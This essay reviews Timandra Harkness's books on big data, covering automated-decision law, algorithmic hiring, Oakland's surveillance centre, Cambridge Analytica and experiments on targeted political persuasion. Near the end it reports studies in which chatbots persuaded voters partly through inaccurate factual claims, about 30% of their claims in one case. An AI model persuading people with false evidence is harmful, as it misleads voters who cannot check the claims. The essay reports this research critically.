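Harkness sees a role for both human judgment and calculation. According to Chemistry World, she and many of the researchers she interviewed consider human intuition vital for knowing what to do with data. In a 2016 guest post for the analytics company Black Swan Data, she describes prediction as a mixture of human judgment, mathematics and AI, and calls it "a lot more powerful than a hunch". Her own hunch was wrong when her publisher predicted that she would need 550 cups of tea to write *Big Data*. She called the figure risibly low, but drank 254.

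Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the software 73%, and the two together 69%. For photographs of birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. People who know more than the software can tell when to overrule it, but those who know less will often overrule it when it is right. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and as programs improve, there will probably be more tasks like the hotel reviews, where the software does better alone.

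People may keep an advantage longer where nobody can check the answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would score 50%, and *TASTE* estimates that a human expert would score 77%. But the answer key is the researchers' own preferences, revised after discussion, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one of its makers says that such tests are easier to build where research has a clear measure of success. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, write that AI already matches or exceeds people on tasks with verifiable answers.

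In Mind Tools' paraphrase, the book also argues that algorithms can "as yet" decide only about things that can be counted. This argument has aged badly, because software can now turn an essay, a photograph or a tone of voice into numbers. But it is still true that software can use only what somebody has recorded. Harkness's tea spreadsheet left out every cup she drank while travelling and interviewing people, and no analysis could have recovered them. Human judges have gaps in their knowledge too, but they can ask about things that nobody thought to record.

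Harkness also concedes, according to Mind Tools, that fairer algorithms might remove some of the unconscious bias that staff bring to hiring. The evidence is mixed. Bo Cowgill, an economist at Columbia University, ran an experiment in which a program screened applicants for a technology firm. The candidates it picked were 14% more likely than those picked by people to pass the interviews and receive an offer, and they included more people from outside the usual elite colleges. But Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting program that learned from ten years of CVs, mostly men's, and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". That bias came from the examples, whereas Mind Tools says that algorithms only repeat the biases of the people who devise them. An employer can, however, test a program by changing one word on a thousand CVs, which is much harder to do with a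 manager.

In a 2016 interview Harkness said that the urge to rely on big data instead of human judgment reflects our opinion of people more than the technology. That may sometimes be true, but a patient who prefers the eye software because it makes fewer mistakes isn't showing contempt for doctors. The urge also isn't universal. In 2015 experiments, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often went back to human forecasts, even when they had seen the algorithm make better ones.

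### Who decides, and who answers for it

Making predictions more accurate does not settle what a decision should achieve. In *The Problem Isn't Technology, It's Us*, a 2024 podcast, Harkness and Iona Italia discuss job advertisements that software shows to the people most likely to click. In many fields those people are men, so fewer women see the advertisement and apply, although the employer wanted a more varied workforce. Predicting clicks better would make this worse. Somebody has to notice that clicks were the wrong target. A more capable program might also detect this, but the employer must still decide what kind of workforce it wants.

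Mind Tools also says in its summary that when a machine refuses you a loan or a job, "there's no scope for an appeal". That was already too strong for Britain in 2016, because section 12 of the Data Protection Act 1998 let people ask an organisation to reconsider many significant decisions it had taken solely by automatic means. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, goes further by giving people a right not to be subject to such decisions unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene.

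The word "solely" is the weak point in the rules. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) describes a broad consensus that human supervision is the key to sound automated decisions, and that a prediction doesn't in itself break the rules if it forms only part of a person's decision. An organisation might therefore hope to escape the rules by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

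Britain has since loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", and the general restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, organisations may use software alone if they tell people about it and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

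In a 2022 study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people generally can't do the supervising these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable. He wants agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that the proposed oversight works, before they use it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to address part of this objection. It requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people in charge can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, and override or stop them. That rule was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it.

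Green's criticism is strongest when the supervisor has the same data as the machine and thirty seconds to approve its answer. An appeal can give the reviewer information the software lacked. If the computer has confused you with a neighbour who has the same name, for example, you can bring a passport. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people add something in this situation.

Courts have a further reason to keep a human judge. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that predictions drawn from whole populations conflict with the law's commitment to judging each person individually. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, makes the related argument, in a passage Simon Willison quoted in 2025, that a judge who must ground a decision in law cannot rest it on "an approximation of previous cases unknown to you". Software that finds the actual cases would help, but a more accurate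 approximation would not, because the judge still couldn't explain the ruling.

But keeping a person in charge does not guarantee good government. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) argues that AI increases the power of whoever uses it, including people who want less democracy. In her *UnHerd* article, Harkness holds the humans who set AI in motion responsible for future harms and asks governments to make its users accountable. She admits it may be unclear who should end up in court when an AI system finds its own way to disrupt an electricity grid. The user gave the instruction, but the developer may have known much more about what the system would do with it. A law that held only users responsible would give developers less reason to make their systems safe.

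### "The autonomous self cannot be quantified"

Mind Tools calls this sentence from the book "something of a statement of faith", which seems right. Harkness had been interested in the question for some time. In *Blaspheming against the prophets of scientism* (2014), she reviewed the philosopher Mary Midgley's attack on the view that humans are just bundles of molecules. Asked about her work in 2016, Harkness said she thought there was something about people that machines couldn't model, but had trouble saying what it was.

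The claim could mean that no program will ever know you as a person does. Harkness told Italia about a program that analysed her Twitter account and classified her as a man of about 30. It had compared her posts on maths and motorcycles with everybody else's and found the nearest match, whereas a friend knows her as an individual. In an interview with Silicon Republic she described an online tool that predicted she would die at 84, then at 89 when she entered a posher postcode nearby. Both stories are funny, but they involve crude software with very little data. A program with years of somebody's messages might do much better, and friends also guess wrong, so this version of the claim gets weaker as machines improve.

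The other meaning is moral. "I'm not a data point, I am a human being," Harkness writes, in a line Kirkus quotes, and better predictions could not refute that. A bank that turned down an applicant would still owe her a reason, even if a program could predict every choice she would ever make.

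## Privacy, profiling and political advertising

Harkness's argument about privacy starts with machines that routinely keep records. A researcher told her, in a remark that Kirkus quotes, that "any interaction between man and machine" now leaves a log entry. Phones log their location, shops log what loyalty-card holders buy, and websites log what visitors read. Sometimes people knowingly trade their data for a benefit. In *The Data Economy*, a later interview on the Stats + Stories podcast, Harkness gives the example of Tesco's Clubcard. Tesco openly offered discounts in return for shopping records, and the card was optional. She says a lot of data collection now is not explicit.

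The next step, joining records that different organisations collected for different reasons, is older than computers. In nineteenth-century America, according to Harkness, people wrote to mail-order firms describing their symptoms, and the firms sold their names, addresses and ailments to other suppliers. One man in Chicago shot his former business partner dead in a quarrel over a mailing list. Shopkeepers, meanwhile, wanted lists of which strangers paid their debts. The credit and marketing lists eventually merged, and data brokers now sell profiles that combine what people buy, whether they pay and where they live.

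Such records can reveal things that people did not choose to disclose. In *The narcissism of the digital world*, an extract from her 2024 book, Harkness cites a 2013 paper by Michal Kosinski and colleagues, who used the Facebook "likes" of about 58,000 volunteers to predict their personal traits. Given a pair of men, one gay and one straight, the model correctly identified the gay man 88% of the time, although fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay. Applied to a large group, the model would wrongly label many straight men as gay, because gay men are a small minority. Forecasts of homicide have the same problem. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a man wrongly labelled gay could be in as much danger as one labelled correctly.

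Finally, organisations use the result to sort people. According to Mind Tools' summary, banks and employers search a huge range of sources, including social media, for patterns they don't like. Harkness also discusses officials who use facts such as domestic violence or a single-parent home to identify people "at risk". These officials mean well but may stigmatise the people they want to help.

In her 2024 interview with Italia, Harkness explains real-time bidding, in which advertisers compete for space on a web page while it loads. The company that fills the space tells them which categories the visitor belongs to, and the highest bidder usually gets the slot. In an example she had from an advertising platform, it might cost $1 to reach a football fan and $1.32 to reach a male football fan in Argentina.

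The argument is persuasive because people who agree to one use of their data haven't agreed to every later use. A shopper who wants money off biscuits hasn't agreed to let a lender draw conclusions from the purchase. European law now recognises this. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific and informed, and organisations generally can't reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for. In practice, many people click "accept" just to close the consent notice.

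### Oakland's Domain Awareness Center

Harkness's surveillance example comes from Oakland, California, where she walked around with Brian Hofer, a local lawyer who had campaigned against the city's Domain Awareness Center. She describes the walk in *How Oakland Almost Became an Orwellian Surveillance City* (Harkness, 2016), an excerpt from *Big Data*.

The centre began as a federally funded security project for the port. By 2013 the plan had grown to cover the whole city. *Brian Hofer*, an ACLU of Northern California page introducing his writing, lists more than 700 cameras in schools and public housing, face recognition, automatic number-plate readers and 300 terabytes of storage. Hofer also listed for Harkness earthquake and tsunami warnings, and ShotSpotter, a network of microphones for detecting gunfire.

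Emergency staff could already see much of this on separate systems, but the new software would have put it all on one screen. Hofer told Harkness that "the good is also the risk." During a chemical fire, the screen might show which way the smoke was heading, but it might also show that Hofer had visited a marijuana dispensary, then an abortion clinic, then a protest.

The city had no rules to separate the two uses. Hofer told KALW (2015), a San Francisco radio station, that Oakland had no policies on its surveillance equipment. The station also reported that the police kept number-plate records for only six months, partly because they took up so much storage space. Storage gets cheaper every year, so this limit is a poor safeguard for privacy.

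In July 2013 a resident asked the city council where its privacy policy was, but the council voted unanimously to proceed with the project. Campaigners then obtained the project's documents, threatened to sue and brought together 45 organisations. Some 200 people spoke at the deciding meeting in March 2014. The council confined the centre to the port, dropped the face recognition and number-plate readers, and banned it from keeping data.

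The campaign also led to a permanent privacy commission, which Hofer chaired. According to a 2017 profile of him on Issuu, city agencies had to tell the commission about any surveillance technology they used, even if it cost the city nothing, then agree a policy for it and report back at least once a year. In December 2025 the council still approved a $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, which makes number-plate cameras, despite objections from privacy campaigners. Unlike in 2013, however, the debate took place in public before the purchase.

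### Clegg's objections, and the butler

The Oakland excerpt supports Clegg's complaint about one-sided interviews, though Harkness herself raises some of the benefits with Hofer. When he explains how the system could track a chemical fire, she finishes his sentence by suggesting it would save lives, and he agrees. He also mentions a murder trial in which a ShotSpotter recording had captured the victim naming his killer.

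The excerpt includes nobody who could challenge Hofer's facts. He says an audit found ShotSpotter only 7% accurate, but the excerpt doesn't explain what the 7% measured, which a police officer might have asked. When Chicago's inspector general examined the same technology in 2021, officers had found evidence of a gun crime after about 9% of alerts. Some of the other alerts were presumably fireworks, but some may have been real shots that hit nobody and left no trace. A figure of that kind measures how often alerts were useful to the police, not how often the microphones correctly detected gunfire.

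One objection to the book's argument is that if the same software can track both smoke and protesters, a fire chief's enthusiasm, however justified, doesn't remove the need for rules about tracking protesters. According to Hofer, even the councillors didn't know what the system could do until the campaigners told them. Still, readers can't judge whether the benefits justify a loss of privacy without hearing from someone who wants those benefits.

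Clegg also objects to Harkness's distaste for couples who can see each other's location on their phones. He thinks her reasons shouldn't trouble a married couple, and points out that anyone who wants to be secretive can turn the phone off. He is right about willing couples. They know what they are sharing and with whom, so the arrangement meets the book's own test of consent better than most of the practices it describes. But when a partner is used to seeing a location, turning the phone off is noticeable, and doing it every Thursday evening invites questions. Someone with a controlling partner may not be free to turn it off. The company that runs the app probably receives the couple's locations too.

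Harkness also gives the friendly view of profiling, comparing it to a "personal butler", which reassured the Chemistry World reviewer. The comparison is fair about the convenience, but a butler works for the householder, whereas advertisers pay for adverts. Harkness later corrected this herself in the 2024 extract, where she likens the smart home to a "digital Wolf Hall", after Hilary Mantel's novel of Tudor intrigue, where servants fetch what you ask for but are loyal to other masters.

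The book has a short appendix on managing your own privacy. Mind Tools calls the advice valuable but expects most people who work with sensitive data to know it already, and a reviewer on Goodreads says much the same. Such advice can reduce the data your own phone shares, but it does much less to limit what data brokers infer about you or what your friends share.

### Did online adverts decide the votes of 2016?

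In the best-known privacy scandal since the book appeared, most of the data came from friends of people who had installed a Facebook app. According to The Psychologist, about 270,000 people installed the app, a personality quiz made by Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge. At the time, Facebook let such apps collect data about users' friends, so Kogan obtained information on 50 million people, an estimate Facebook later raised to as many as 87 million. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, which made 30 million psychological profiles of voters. The aim was microtargeting, which means using data about a person to choose which messages they see.

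The full story broke in March 2018, nine months after Harkness's paperback. The chapter she added to it had already considered whether targeted adverts swung the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American presidential election, and Mind Tools reports that she thought they had not. She warned that fears about big data risked becoming a moral panic. A Goodreads reviewer quotes a similar line from the book, that only voters "incapable of rational thought" could be "swayed against [their] will by online adverts, however well-aimed".

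Harkness has mostly proved right about Cambridge Analytica. Britain's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, fined Facebook £500,000 in 2018 over its handling of users' data. In October 2020 Denham reported to Parliament that Cambridge Analytica had played no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party. Denham also found that the firm's methods were mostly standard and used widely available technology, and that its staff had doubted some of its claims to clients. Clarke (2020), in *How the Cambridge Analytica scandal unravelled*, wrote that the firm's supposedly pivotal role in the two votes had become "ever harder to maintain".

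Denham was investigating whether organisations had broken data protection law, though, not whether adverts change votes. Cambridge Analytica worked for Donald Trump's campaign, and Vote Leave advertised heavily online through a different firm. To find out whether such advertising works, researchers have to decide at random who receives it.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018 and put the average effect of campaign contact on how Americans vote in general elections at zero. Most of those campaigns used letters, phone calls and doorstep visits, so the result says little about Facebook. Two later experiments fill the gap:

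- Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million online campaign against Trump in 2020, with two million voters in five swing states. It had no detectable effect on overall turnout. It seems to have raised turnout by 0.4 of a percentage point among people who leaned towards Joe Biden, and lowered it by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump.
- Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political adverts for six weeks before the same election from the feeds of some of their 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users, chosen at random. They found no detectable effect on turnout or on what people thought of the candidates.

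Allcott's team removed both parties' adverts at once, so a campaign might still gain something if it advertised and its opponent did not. In survey experiments reported in 2020, Alexander Coppock and colleagues showed people individual adverts, mostly from the 2016 presidential race, and found that an advert shifted vote choice by about 0.7 of a percentage point on average.

A small effect can matter in a close election. Trump won in 2016 by about 78,000 votes across Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, out of nearly 14 million. If 39,000 of his voters there, fewer than three in every thousand people who voted, had switched to Hillary Clinton, she would have won the presidency. No experiment can rule out an effect of that size. But in a race that close, almost anything could have made the difference, and Clinton was advertising too. Reversing the Brexit referendum would have required about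 635,000 Leave voters to switch, or 19 in every thousand people who voted. Harkness's conclusion is therefore much safer for Brexit than for Trump's victory.

Harkness's reasoning is weaker than her conclusion. A campaign needs to persuade only a few undecided people, and voters don't have to be irrational, because an advert can change a sensible person's mind by telling them something relevant.

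### Personalised messages and persuasive conversations

Much of the fear about Cambridge Analytica was that adverts written for people's personalities would be far harder to resist. Sandra Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) seemed to confirm this when they reported that Facebook adverts matched to people's personalities led to up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. But their beauty advert produced only 390 purchases among the 3.1 million people it reached, about one for every 8,000. Other researchers pointed out that Facebook's software had helped choose who saw each version, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

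Targeting has been less impressive in political tests. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) found that targeted messages could outperform a single message shown to everyone by 70% or more on one policy issue, but had much less advantage on another. Choosing messages by several traits worked no better than choosing them by one, which weakens the case for elaborate profiles.

Conversation seems to make more difference than personalisation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, December 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 language models could persuade nearly 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those a model had tried to persuade with a control group. Depending on the model, talking to it moved people 41% to 52%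 further than reading a persuasive message it had written. Personalising what the model said added only about half a point. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points.

It did so mainly by packing in facts and evidence, and about 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. At least a third of the effect remained a month later. The inaccuracy complicates Harkness's faith in a rational electorate, because people who respond to evidence can be misled by false evidence that they have no time to check.

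*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* the same week and tested the method on real elections. Two months before the 2024 vote, about 2,300 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Trump or Kamala Harris. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier research had found for video adverts. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, where people probably knew less about the candidates, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

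One experiment does suggest that personalisation makes a model more persuasive. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than the human opponents only when it had the participant's age, politics and similar details. But the debates were short and highly structured, and Hackenburg's experiments were far larger.

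These people had all agreed to take part, but most voters can close the chat window. If one in fifty of the people a campaign approached were willing to chat, an effect of 3.9 points would average less than a tenth of a point across everyone approached. That average could rise a lot if people start asking the chatbots they already use how to vote, because nobody would have to persuade them to chat.

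In the 2026 US midterms, campaigns also spent money promoting adverts made with AI. The spending reflects what campaigns hoped would work, or what was cheap to make, but it doesn't measure whether the adverts changed anybody's vote. The experiments with chatbots aren't much evidence about these adverts either, because a video can't answer a voter's objections.

### "Technology Is Not the Problem"

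Harkness's second book on data, *Technology Is Not the Problem* (2024), began as a sequel to the first. She told Italia that she had meant to explain how companies collect data and build profiles, but became more interested in why people put up with it. When she was writing *Big Data*, people were "genuinely surprised and horrified" to learn how much companies recorded. By 2024 most people knew about it and complained, but carried on as before.

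Harkness argues that people want others to recognise them as the individuals they feel themselves to be, and that personalised technology appeals to this wish. "We have personalising technology because of our shrinking sense of who we are," she writes. The idea came to her when fashion companies invited her to Berlin to talk about data. The fashion industry had always sold people ways to show others who they are, and social media seemed to her to do the same.

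This is a better explanation of why people post photographs of their lunch than of why a weather app sells their location. In 2021 Apple began to make iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most people refused, and Meta, which owns Facebook, expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in 2022. People kept using Facebook, so they evidently wanted something from it, but much of the tracking had depended on not asking them. Harkness recognises part of this when she calls the data economy an asymmetric world, in which a few companies collect data about everybody and use it for their own purposes.

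Harkness has hardly changed her mind about political adverts. She writes that journalists who believed microtargeting tricked voters in 2016 "should relax", because the techniques are far less powerful than Cambridge Analytica claimed. She also takes back the line that big data knows you better than you know yourself, which she "shamelessly used" to sell *Big Data*. Her reason is close to the book's claim that the self cannot be quantified.

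Harkness worries that microtargeting stops her from seeing what other people are being told. If a party promises one thing to her and another to her neighbour, the two of them can't argue about the same programme before they vote. This harm doesn't depend on the adverts persuading anybody, so the experiments aren't evidence against it. Public archives of political adverts, which Facebook and Google opened in 2018, are a partial remedy. The European Union has gone further, with rules that since October 2025 have required labels on political adverts and restricted targeting. Meta and Google stopped selling political adverts there rather than comply. Neither the archives nor the EU rules cover private conversations with chatbots, which may be more persuasive than adverts.

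Her recent work returns to surveillance. In Metacast's podcast episode *Technology Isn't the Problem… We Are* (February 2026), Harkness discusses face recognition and what could happen if intimate data fell into authoritarian hands. Hofer had made a similar point in *Big Data*, with his story of Cubans who would not say Castro's name in public for fear of informers. The newer element is how little effort it takes to search old public posts, which until recently somebody had to read through themselves. Index on Censorship's *Contents* (2025) introduces an article by Harkness on how AI can trawl social media for every word a person has ever written.
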